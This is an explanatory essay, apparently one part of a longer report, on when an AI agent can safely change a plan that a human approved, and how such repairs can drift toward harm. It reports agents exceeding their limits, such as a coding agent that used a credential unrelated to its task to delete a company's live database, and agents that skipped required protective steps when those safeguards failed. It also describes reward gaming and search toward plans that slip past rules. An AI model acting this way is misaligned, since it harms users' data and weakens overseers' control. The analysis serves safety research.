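Suppose the engineer was 95% sure that nobody else would be working on the network. The link has a 2% chance of failing on an ordinary night and a 50% chance during maintenance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the engineer's assumption is true once the link has failed:

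(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.019 / 0.044 ≈ 43%.

In 1,000 such nights, 950 would be ordinary, and the link would fail on 19 of them. The other 50 would have maintenance, and the link would fail on 25 of those. So only 19 of the 44 failures would happen on ordinary nights.

Confidence falls this far because the failure is 25 times as likely when the assumption is false. If brief timeouts happen on 10% of ordinary nights and 12% of maintenance nights, the engineer should still be about 94% sure of the assumption after seeing one. Switching to the backup link is a plan distance of 2 after either the failure or a timeout, so both faults use the same amount of an edit budget.

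The difference can decide whether to wait for a review. Suppose the plan has a 1% chance of losing the data during maintenance and no chance otherwise. The risk was 1 in 2,000 when the engineer approved the plan. It is about 1 in 1,700 after the timeout and 1 in 176 after the link failure. In the earlier example, where waiting until morning cost $2,000, skipping the review was better only if the risk was below 1 in 400. The executor should therefore carry on after the timeout and wait after the link failure, even if the backup link is safe. The engineer would also have to review the whole plan, because the risk isn't in the changed step.

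All these figures are invented, and the calculation matters only when faults have causes in common. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013), which works out when an agent should check the conditions that later steps need, assumes for simplicity that each condition fails independently of the others. Under that assumption, a dead link is no evidence about the routing. That may be reasonable for a link and a disk, but less so for two parts of the same network. The executor may also be able to find out the cause by asking the network team whether maintenance is under way, which costs much less than a night of lost orders.

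### What an edit can run into

A substitute step often uses something that the approver had no reason to think about, such as a backup link that other departments also rely on. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must scan files for sensitive content before uploading them. Several programs share the scanner's usage allowance, and if another program uses it up, the agent can't scan the files but can still upload them.

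Other people and agents also keep working while the executor does. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, include a case in which an agent reads that no job is using a file and decides to delete it, but a new job starts to depend on the file before the deletion goes through. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability: the agent checks something in one step and acts on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between. *Approved Too Late* (2026) considers systems that keep changing on their own after an AI judge approves an action and before the action runs. The problem also occurs in commercial products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found approvals that remained in effect after the reasons for them no longer held in 5 of 17 published advisories about agent software.

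Agents differ in how well they notice such changes. In an insurance-claim task from *EnvOS* (2026), a policy changed after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 checked the policy again without prompting and succeeded in all 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 when the interface showed it the current policy again. That improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and each condition had only 10 runs.

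The situation also includes whatever the executor has already done. If the new server starts to fail between steps 4 and 5, the executor can safely point users back to the old server, because nobody has saved anything since the copy. If the server fails an hour after step 5 and step 6 hasn't run yet, the same edit leaves behind everything customers have saved since step 5, which is 18,000 records at five a second. Money already spent can't be recovered either. If the comparison in step 3 finds missing records, the company has already spent $410, and repeating the copy and the comparison would bring the total for the whole plan to $840.

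### Access wider than the task

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. To delete the storage volume, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

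The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore at the time was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway, the hosting company that later restored the data, offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make clear which one to choose. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command directly, as the agent did, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

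When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, so it's weak evidence of what led to the command. Crane's own mistake is better documented. PocketOS didn't know how much the token could do, so if someone there had reviewed a repair that used it, they might well have thought the token could affect only web domains.

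Crane describes a routine task rather than a reviewed list of steps, so it isn't a case of an agent altering a formally approved plan. It does show how large a change one repair step can make, even though adding a single command to a plan is a distance of only 1.

The facts are less clear in an outage linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times spoke to four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

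Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

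Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval normally required. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, write that Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off, which makes it sound as if the agent got around a working control, but the press account suggests that the control didn't apply.

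Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both say access was wider than it should have been. Amazon has since started requiring peer review for access to live systems. Neither account mentions an approved list of steps, so this case too is about how much a single change can do.

### Checking again before each step

An executor could avoid many of these failures by rechecking each step's preconditions just before running it. Once the engineer has written down that deleting the old database requires users to be on the new server, the executor would detect the routing reset when it finds users on the old server, and it would stop. With the original table, which requires only that the old database exist, it would go ahead with the deletion.

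Checking one step at a time can reveal a problem too late to do much about it. It would be better to learn before step 1 that the new server will run out of disk space than to find out while customers can't save anything. *Explainable Planning* (2017) says that people usually discover a plan's failure when it's too late to replan efficiently. It describes a planning system, ROSPlan, that lists the fixed facts the plan's preconditions depend on and compares every new observation with the list. If a robot's plan relies on a passage between two points, ROSPlan can detect that the passage has closed before the robot gets there.

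Two of the repair algorithms that Zaidins and colleagues compare also look ahead. One follows causal links to find later steps that will fail, and the other simulates the rest of the plan. But these methods check only conditions that someone has written down.

Zheng and colleagues measured what different checks catch, using 16 database operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe in any setting, compared with 66.0% of unchecked writes in one of the busiest settings. A check just before the write therefore catches nearly all changes that happen while an agent is reasoning or an engineer is asleep, but it misses those in the fraction of a second between the check and the write.

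The database can close that gap by checking the stated conditions as part of the write and changing a record only if they hold at that instant. With this method, Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted attempts. In further tests, the check never stopped any of the five hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover, including the file that a new job had started to use and an approval that had expired.

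A cruder check blocks the write if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. This stopped three of the five hazards without anyone anticipating them. It missed the other two because the changes were in different tables, and it also blocked 80% of the writes that came after a harmless change or were unaffected by one. An executor using this check would repeatedly wake the engineer unnecessarily.

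A check is also useless if the executor can ignore it. Ma and colleagues gave seven language models tasks that required a protective step, such as saving a copy of a file before editing it, and made the protective service fail. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent continued without the protection after the failure. With random faults, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so someone looking only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Agents also acted without the required protection in a third of the runs that had no fault.

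In another experiment, agents kept planning unprotected operations in 68 runs even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. Ma and colleagues then tested software that checks the requirements immediately before each sensitive action and blocks the action if they aren't met. They observed no loss of protection in 576 runs with the software and 97 losses in the 288 runs without it. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. After faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the software only blocked actions, and 21 of 33 when it also reported what was missing and how to proceed safely.

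Even an enforced check wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had covered only the conditions the command needed to run, because the volume existed and the token was valid. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the command as it would one from any authorised program.

A check can also miss a problem that is no longer visible when the check runs. Suppose the network team notices the routing reset after ten minutes and sends customers back to the new server, but the customers have already saved 3,000 records on the old one. Just before step 6, the executor finds users on the new server and a copy marked as verified, so every precondition holds and it deletes the records. To prevent this, the engineer would need to add a precondition that nobody has written to the old database since the copy. The executor could check that easily, but an engineer who assumed that nobody else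 was changing the network would have had little reason to include it.

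## When the executor searches for the edit that best serves its objective

A routing reset that destroys customers' records is bad luck, since nobody chose it for its effects. But an executor may compare many possible repairs and choose the one that scores highest on some objective, such as a low cost or an early finish. Even if small edits rarely do harm, the one it chooses this way may be far from typical.

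### Counting the plans within reach

Suppose an approved plan has 20 steps and the executor can use any of 200 actions as a step. Replacing one step with any of the 199 other actions gives 20 × 199 = 3,980 different plans. Replacing two steps gives 190 × 199² = 7,524,190 plans, because there are 190 pairs of steps and 199 possible new actions for each step in a pair.

Suppose also, to invent a figure, that 1 in 100,000 of the edited plans would run and lose customer data.

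| Steps replaced | Plans within reach | Expected number that lose data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,980 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7,524,190 | 75 |
| 3 | 8,983,882,860 | About 90,000 |

An executor that picked one of the 7.5 million double substitutions at random would almost never lose the data. But if the 75 plans that lose the data score highest on its objective, an executor that compares all 7.5 million will always pick one of those 75. The plan distance is 4 in both cases.

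Two changes can also cause harm together that neither causes alone. Adding one $40 step to the database plan stays within the $60 margin, but adding two exceeds it and brings the total cost to $520.

If harm is unrelated to the score, the winning plan loses data 1 time in 100,000, however many plans the executor compares. In practice, harmful plans often score well, because protection takes money and time. The comparison in step 3 costs $100 of the database plan's $440 and serves only to make sure that the copy is complete. If the executor's objective is a low cost and doesn't mention a verified copy, replacing the comparison with a $5 check that the new database isn't empty would save $95. Only the copying step offers a bigger saving, and the cheapest way to copy the data may be through an outside company.

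Executors rarely compare every possible plan, but even a partial search can lead them to a harmful one. Suppose the harmful plans score highest, and the executor draws double substitutions at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 100 draws, the chance that it picks a harmful plan is about 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 draws the chance is almost 10%, and with a million it is nearly certain. In the earlier example of the sleeping engineer, skipping the review was better only if the risk of losing the data was below 1 in 400. This executor's risk reaches that level at about 250 draws, even though every plan it considers is equally close to the approved one.

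### How much one step can contain

An executor usually has far more than 200 actions. Planning researchers count an action separately for each combination of details, so copying the data to server A is one action and copying it to server B is another. A copy command with 50 possible sources and 50 possible destinations counts as 2,500 actions. If a command accepts free text, the number is practically unlimited. With 95 printable characters, there are more than 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but an executor that writes code well doesn't need to search through those.

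Many agents can also run scripts, which may contain any number of commands. An executor that replaces an approved step with a script has moved a distance of only 2, but the script could carry out an entirely different plan. An edit budget of 2 therefore doesn't limit what an executor can do if it can run scripts.

The distance also depends on how the engineer divides the plan into steps. If the engineer writes the database move as one script of 60 commands, an executor that rewrites ten of them changes one step, which gives a distance of 2. If the engineer makes each command a separate step, the same ten changes give a distance of 20.

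An approver can deal with this by restricting which edits the executor can make, as well as how many. For example, the engineer could let the executor change only the copying step, and only to one of two other internal links. The engineer can then check both possible edits in advance. The edit budget adds no protection here, because the plan is protected by the short list of allowed edits.

### The closest plan that the rules allow

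The engineer could forbid the bad edits that come to mind instead of listing what the executor may do. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how this can fail. If developers penalise the plan a system ranks highest, its new top-ranked plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. After they penalise all forced drugging by machines, it plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each plan stays close to the one before and keeps the objectionable part, because drugging people earned the high score.

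Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko provided a real example in the early 1980s. In a naval wargame, it found that damaged warships could trade places with ships held in reserve. The organisers changed the rules to make the exchange slower. Under the new rules, one tactic was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it didn't slow the fleet.

In the database example, suppose the executor first proposes copying the data through an outside transfer service because it is cheap. The engineer forbids that service and approves the plan with the internal link. When the link fails, the executor switches to a second outside service. The repaired plan differs from both the approved plan and the rejected plan only in the copying step, so it is at distance 2 from each. If a plan inherited approval by being close to an approved plan, it should also inherit rejection by being close to a rejected one, and this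 plan would be both approved and rejected.

According to Arbital, the problem arises only under three conditions. The system has to search for plans by their results, so that whatever favoured the forbidden plan also favours similar plans. There have to be too many possibilities for people to list the bad ones, unlike in tic-tac-toe, where they could list them all. The system must also lack a full definition of what people want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its developers don't need to keep adding rules about which positions are good.

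One possible remedy is for the executor to learn what the rules have in common. An engineer who has forbidden two outside services wants the executor to conclude that no customer data should leave the company, as a human colleague probably would after the first prohibition. But the same two examples also fit other lessons, such as avoiding those two companies or avoiding whatever makes the engineer object. An executor that learned the last of these could end up managing the engineer instead of protecting the data. Yudkowsky prefers to have AI systems work from a list of permitted strategies, which for the database would be the short list of internal links.

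### Distance as a limit and distance as the goal

An edit budget uses distance as a limit. The executor looks for the plan π′ that

maximises its score U(π′), subject to D(π, π′) ≤ k,

where π is the approved plan and k is the budget. Inside the limit, the executor's own objective decides everything. The plan-repair method of Saetti and Scala, which they call RESA, instead makes distance the goal. It looks for the plan that

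minimises D(π, π′), subject to π′ solving the problem.

The executor's preferences have much less influence when it can only replace a failed step. Suppose one step of the 20-step plan fails, and the only remedy is to replace it and leave the other steps in order. This allows at most 199 revised plans. If 1 in 100,000 plans is harmful, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.002, compared with 75 among the double substitutions.

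Minimising distance can also be practical. Using one standard search method, Saetti and Scala found the closest plan in 234 of 318 test problems, but an optimal plan from scratch in only 125.

When several plans tie, the executor can still choose among them. A backup link and an outside storage company both give a distance of 2, and RESA ranks them equally. An executor that breaks ties by cost may choose the outside company. Because the standard distance ignores order, any workable reordering also ties with the approved order. With only the preconditions in the engineer's original table, the swap that loses 600 records counts as workable.

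The definition of "solving the problem" matters even more. Suppose the program that compares the two databases crashes, and the stated goal requires only that users are on the new server with a copy of the data. Skipping the comparison gives a distance of 1, while running it with a different program gives 2, so the closest plan that meets the goal skips the comparison and then deletes the old database. The engineer could prevent this by making a verified copy part of the goal or a precondition of the deletion.

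RESA also needs a planner that finds the true minimum. Lama stops at a workable plan without proving that it is the best. When RESA used Lama in Termes, a construction domain, its plans were an average distance of 1,160 from the old plan, compared with 605 for plans made from scratch. Saetti and Scala think the old plans in Termes were too long to guide the search. In the other six domains, RESA's plans were closer to the old plans than plans made from scratch were.

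Developers who train language models on human feedback often use distance in a third way, by subtracting a penalty from the model's score as its behaviour drifts from that of an earlier version.

### Choosing at random among the better repairs

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed limiting how strongly the executor selects for its objective instead of how far its plan can be from the original. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work, which Taylor presented in 2016. Her proposed system, a quantilizer, starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the repairs that experienced engineers make, weighted by how often they make them. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

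Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely repairs and one of them loses the data. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 1,000 that score highest. If the harmful repair is among them, the chance of picking it is 1 in 1,000; otherwise it is zero. An optimizer would pick the harmful repair every time if it scored highest.

In general, a quantilizer picks any given repair at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If the distribution produces a harmful repair with probability ε, then

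P(harm) ≤ ε/q.

The same factor limits the expected harm. Taylor also showed that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any method that keeps expected harm within this factor, whatever the harms turn out to be.

A risk of 1 in 1,000 would be low enough to justify skipping the review when the engineer is asleep (the threshold was 1 in 400), but not when the engineer is at the next desk (the threshold was 1 in 80,000). If q is as small as ε, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

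An edit budget limits how many steps a repair can change, whereas a quantilizer chooses from the repairs that engineers would make. A quantilizer may therefore choose a repair that shares no steps with the approved plan, if engineers often make such repairs, but it will never choose a one-step edit that no engineer would make.

All this depends on having a trustworthy distribution. The company would need records of about 300,000 independent repairs, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that harmful repairs are rarer than 1 in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model to imitate people and sampling plans from it. But the model might imitate someone careless, and the more samples the executor draws to find a better plan, the more likely it is to get one that no trustworthy person would carry out. Sampling can also take a lot of computation, since finding a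 plan in the top 1% takes about 100 samples on average and one in the top millionth takes about a million.

The bound on expected harm also assumes that harm is counted without subtracting benefits elsewhere. Suppose some ordinary repairs have large hidden benefits and others have large hidden harms, and these roughly cancel out. The repairs look fine on average, but a quantilizer might select the harmful ones. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee requires a limit on how far a plan's true value can exceed its score. Carey proves that without this limit, either pure imitation of the trusted distribution or pure optimization offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If there is also no limit on how far a plan's true value can fall below its score, only imitation has any guarantee.

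Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. Suppose 1 in 100,000 pairs of repairs is harmful in combination. If the executor selects from the top 1% of pairs, the risk rises by at most a factor of 100, to 1 in 1,000. If it selects each repair separately from the top 1% of options for that repair, the risk could rise by a factor of 100 × 100, to 1 in 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which excludes harmful combinations.

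Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated objective differed from the intended one. In one, the designer wanted a car to reach a finish line but rewarded it for being far to the right, so the optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop but rewarded it for leaning forward, so the optimizer made it fall over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

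Quantilizers did better than the optimizers on the intended objective in all three games. In the car and pinball games, they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated human players. The only quantilizer that clearly beat imitation was the one using the top 1% in the hopping game. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would help most. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

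### Bad plans near most long plans

A general mathematical result addresses how close long plans are to bad ones. It measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of the same length differ. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) applied the result to image classifiers and similar systems in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They showed that, under certain conditions, if a classifier makes some errors, most inputs are close to one it gets wrong.

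Applied to plans, the result concerns sequences of n steps in which each step is random and independent of the others. Suppose a share ε of these plans are bad. The share of plans that are more than b substitutions away from every bad plan is then at most

e^(−b²/n) / ε.

If 1% of plans are bad, this limit falls to 1% when b = √(n × ln 10,000), which is about 3√n. So 99% of plans with 100 steps are within about 30 substitutions of a bad one. For plans with 10,000 steps, the distance is about 304 substitutions, or 3% of the steps.

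The percentage of steps that must change to make a typical plan bad shrinks as plans get longer, because the random choices even out more. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 50% chance of being a shortcut, and a plan is bad if it has 62 or more shortcuts. About 1% of plans are bad. A typical plan has 50 shortcuts, so 12 substitutions, or 12% of the steps, would make it bad. With 10,000 steps, the worst 1% of plans have at least about 116 more shortcuts than the typical 5,000, so changing just over 1% of the steps is enough.

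An executor would be unlikely to reach one of these bad plans by accident. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) explain that random samples near a given point will probably miss the bad set, but they prove that an efficient search can find a nearby bad point if it can test whether any given point is bad. An executor with such a test could therefore find a bad plan even when the plan is long and there are far too many possible edits to compare one by one. A version of the result also holds when changes to some steps count for more than changes to others.

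Unlike the steps in these random sequences, the steps in a real plan aren't independent, because engineers choose them to fit together. Etesami and colleagues extend their result to sequences in which each step depends on the earlier ones, but there they count interventions rather than changed steps. Each intervention may change the later steps too, so the final plan can differ from the original in many more places than there were interventions. An approved plan also isn't a random draw, and a careful engineer may have chosen one that is unusually far from anything bad.

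The 1% figure is also unrealistically high, because most random sequences of commands wouldn't run at all. But even if only one sequence in a billion both runs and does harm, 99% of 10,000-step sequences are still within about 503 substitutions of a harmful one, or about 5% of the plan.

The result gives no information for short plans. If a plan has six steps and 1% of plans are bad, the formula gives 7.4 substitutions, which is more than the number of steps. A bad plan can also be much closer than the formula requires. In the database plan, replacing one step is enough to send the data outside.

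The result matters most for edit budgets that grow with the plan. An approver who lets the executor change 5% of the steps allows 5 substitutions in a plan of 100 steps, far fewer than 30. In a plan of 10,000 steps, the same rule allows 500, well over 304.

### Executors with no reason to choose a harmful edit

These counts don't show whether an executor has a reason to pick a harmful plan. If its objective includes all four of the engineer's reasons for approving the plan, and it predicts the results correctly, the 75 harmful plans score badly and it never picks one. Searching then makes the repair safer than choosing at random, which would occasionally select a harmful plan.

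This reply works for such an executor, but it requires more than good intentions. An executor that doesn't care whether the copy is verified will drop the comparison to save $95. Wanting to finish the task can be enough to create a conflict. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, language models sometimes continued without a required protection after the service providing it failed. Those runs show that an agent can put completing a task ahead of protecting it, though they don't show that the models searched for an unprotected route.

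Accurate predictions matter as well. Suppose the executor cares about everything the engineer cares about but misjudges 1 plan in 100,000, rating it excellent when it would lose the data. If the executor compares all 7.5 million double substitutions, it will misjudge about 75 of them, and it will pick one of those because its mistakes inflated their scores.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, doubts that sensible developers would build a system to maximise a stated goal and then add penalties to rule out bad solutions, because that design looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky replies that even systems built on other principles will probably search many possibilities for a maximum at some point. They disagree about how future systems will work, and an engineer with a particular executor can partly avoid that question by finding out how the executor chooses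 repairs.

If the executor switches to the backup link because that is the standard remedy, records of earlier switches are good evidence about this one. They are weaker evidence if it chose the backup link after ranking thousands of alternatives by cost. A coding agent that tries one fix after another until its tests pass is also searching, even if it never scores the fixes. It keeps the one that passes, which may pass only because it skips a protective step.

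## Many small repairs in a row

A coding agent that tries one fix after another may keep several of them, and any plan that runs for long enough will probably break more than once. Premise 2, that the repaired plan differs from the original in few steps, can then become false if the executor compares each new plan only with the one before it. For example, ten repairs that each replace one step, a distance of 2 per repair, can replace half of a 20-step plan and leave it at a distance of 20 from the version the engineer approved.

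The distance from the approved plan is at most the sum of the distances of the repairs. It equals that sum only if each repair changes a different part of the plan. If an executor switches the copying step from the usual link to a backup, and then to a second backup, the plan is still at a distance of 2 from the original, because only that step differs.

A plan can also lose an approved property gradually. Five repairs that each add $15 would take the database plan from $440 to $515, over its $500 ceiling. An executor that checked only whether each version cost about as much as the last would accept all five. Comparing each total with the ceiling would catch the overrun.

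### How the risk adds up

Suppose each repair has a 99% chance of keeping the approved properties, independently of the others. The chance that n repairs in a row all keep them is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten repairs and 60% for fifty. For a 95% chance after fifty repairs, each repair would need about a 99.9% chance of keeping them.

The result depends heavily on whether the repairs are independent. If 1 executor in 100 has a wrong setting that makes all its repairs harmful, and the rest never do harm, the chance that fifty repairs are all safe is 99%. If each repair has the same 1% chance of being harmful, but no two are ever harmful in the same run, the chance is 50%.

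Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors add up when language models repeatedly edit the same document. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and sheet music. In each round trip, the model made a change and then reversed it, for example by splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would end up with the original document. After ten round trips, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

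About 80% of this damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the document's similarity to the original by at least 10 points out of 100. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% would have had one by then. The actual figure may have been lower because some documents are much harder to edit than others, which would concentrate the failures in the same runs.

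A good first edit was also weak evidence that later ones would be good. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but after ten round trips GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. The loss depended on the type of work too, and 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost none. The models were making instructed edits to documents, not repairing plans. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's score rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 72% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

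Accumulated risk can make a review worthwhile even if no single repair would justify one. In the example of the sleeping engineer, waiting for a review would cost $2,000, losing the data would cost $1 million, and the engineer would catch four bad repairs out of five. If a repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the data, reviewing it is worth only $800, so the executor should carry on. But if the engineer could review three such repairs together before any of them did harm, the review would be worth about $2,400, and an executor that considered each repair separately would never ask for it.

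### Comparing with the last approved version

The approver can stop the plan from drifting by requiring the executor to measure every repair from the last version a person approved. With an edit budget of 4, the plan can then never contain more than two substituted steps, however often it breaks. To replace a third step, the executor has to ask for approval or undo one of the other two substitutions.

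This limits the distance from the approved plan but not the number of repairs. An executor could try fifty different copying commands, one after another, and never exceed a distance of 2. If each command has a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all fifty are harmless is only about 60%.

The cap also can't reverse steps the executor has already taken. Suppose the executor starts copying the data through outside storage, the transfer stalls, the usual link recovers, and the executor goes back to the approved copying step. If the distance covers only the steps in the current plan, it is 0 again, even though the storage company now has customer data. Counting finished steps makes the distance 1, for the extra copying attempt. That is still less than the distance of 2 for switching to a harmless backup link.

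Some repair methods treat finished steps as part of the new plan, but this can rule out sensible repairs. In one test by Zaidins and colleagues, a satellite calibrated an instrument and pointed it at a target, but the instrument then lost its calibration. Two of the three algorithms could plan to recalibrate it. The third couldn't, because its rules required an observation between any two calibrations.

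Even a single repair within the cap, such as copying through outside storage, can be harmful. An executor that searches for the best-scoring edit may be especially likely to find a harmful one.

*Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) describes a method that returns to the original plan more directly. When a repaired plan fails again, the system usually discards the earlier repair instead of adding another on top. It carries on with what remains of the original plan and repairs the result at the end. This preserves long stretches of the original, but it would be dangerous when moving a database. If the copying step failed, an executor using the engineer's original table couldn't run the comparison, but it could still follow the other approved steps by pointing users to the new server, allowing writes and deleting the old database,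 and the company would lose all its data.

### When repairs make the plan harder to maintain

An executor that keeps repairing a plan may eventually do better to make a new one. Tewari calls the lasting burden of earlier repairs patch debt, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that hasty software changes cause later. In his model, a plan takes more effort to run as the world drifts from the conditions it was made for, and with each repair since the last new plan. A repair corrects the mismatch with the world but adds to the debt. A new plan removes both but usually takes more effort to make than a repair.

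Suppose an agent runs a nightly backup whose plan breaks once a day. A repair costs $5, a fresh plan costs $65, and each repair adds $2 to the daily running cost until the next fresh plan. If the agent makes a fresh plan at every nth failure and a repair at the others, the average extra cost per day, in dollars, is

4 + n + 60/n.

This is lowest when n = 8, so the agent should make seven repairs and then start afresh. That costs $19.50 a day, compared with $65 for making a fresh plan every time.

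Tewari proves that repair becomes less attractive as the debt grows. An agent that keeps revising its plan will eventually rebuild it if the debt's running cost can exceed the extra cost of replanning. Otherwise, repairing forever may be best. In the backup example, if the debt never added more than $10 a day, endless repairs would cost about $15 a day, less than any schedule with regular rebuilding.

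Tewari assumes that the debt grows with every repair and has not measured it in working agents. He notes that a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce the debt. His model penalizes each repair by its distance from the current plan. After the first repair, the current plan may be one that nobody has approved, so the penalty doesn't measure how far the plan has drifted from the approved one.

The closest measurements come from software. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a program and then extend it in several stages, working only from their own earlier code and the new requirements. The average cost of a stage grew by a factor of 2.2 between the first and the last, even though the share of lines the agents changed fell from 97% in the early stages to 30% in the late ones.

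The programs also became more tangled. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complex functions, rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-built projects. Instructions to write cleaner code made the agents' initial code better but mostly didn't slow the decline.

These results fit Tewari's assumption, but later stages would probably cost more even with tidy code, because the program is bigger and has more features to preserve. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that rewrote the program from scratch at each stage. The agents were also adding features rather than repairing broken plans.

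The document experiment gives some evidence against the idea that earlier damage makes later edits worse. When Laban and colleagues extended it to 50 round trips with four models, the documents kept getting worse, but round trips 5 to 25 caused two to three times as much loss as round trips 25 to 50. If damage compounded, the loss might have sped up, although a badly damaged document also has less left to lose.

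### Hip implants approved by comparison

Measuring from the last approved version helps only if somebody checked that version properly. If the engineer approves each new plan because it is close to the last approved one, the approved version drifts from the original too. The clearest record of approvals built on earlier approvals comes from medical devices in the United States.

Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device onto the market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already sold legally, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces DePuy's ASR XL hip implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010,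 the joint replacement registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

A new device can have several predicates, so the 95 devices do not form a single line. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found a median of 33 ancestors per mesh, over about seven generations. The ASR XL combined three features that were each similar to those of earlier devices but had never appeared together, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

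RAPS also quotes the researchers' finding that the implant's ancestry led back to three hips from before 1976, which had gone out of use because patients needed repeat surgery much more often. Premise 1 fails here, because the originals were not safe enough. If every device in a chain is at least as safe as its predicate, the last is at least as safe as the first, but it may still be unsafe if the first was. The hip implant is better evidence about bad starting points than about gradual decline. The researchers think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the implant's high rate of repeat surgery was apparent in Australian records after nine months.

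*Left to Their Own Devices* gives a clearer example of drift. In 2008, the FDA cleared a test that helps identify where a cancer began. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a kit that tests for illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database. The chain went from drug testing to cancer diagnosis in two comparisons, though the example doesn't show that the cancer test harmed anyone.

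According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, some researchers think that relying on predicates is unsound in general, while others object to it only for high-risk or complex devices. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has been recalled.

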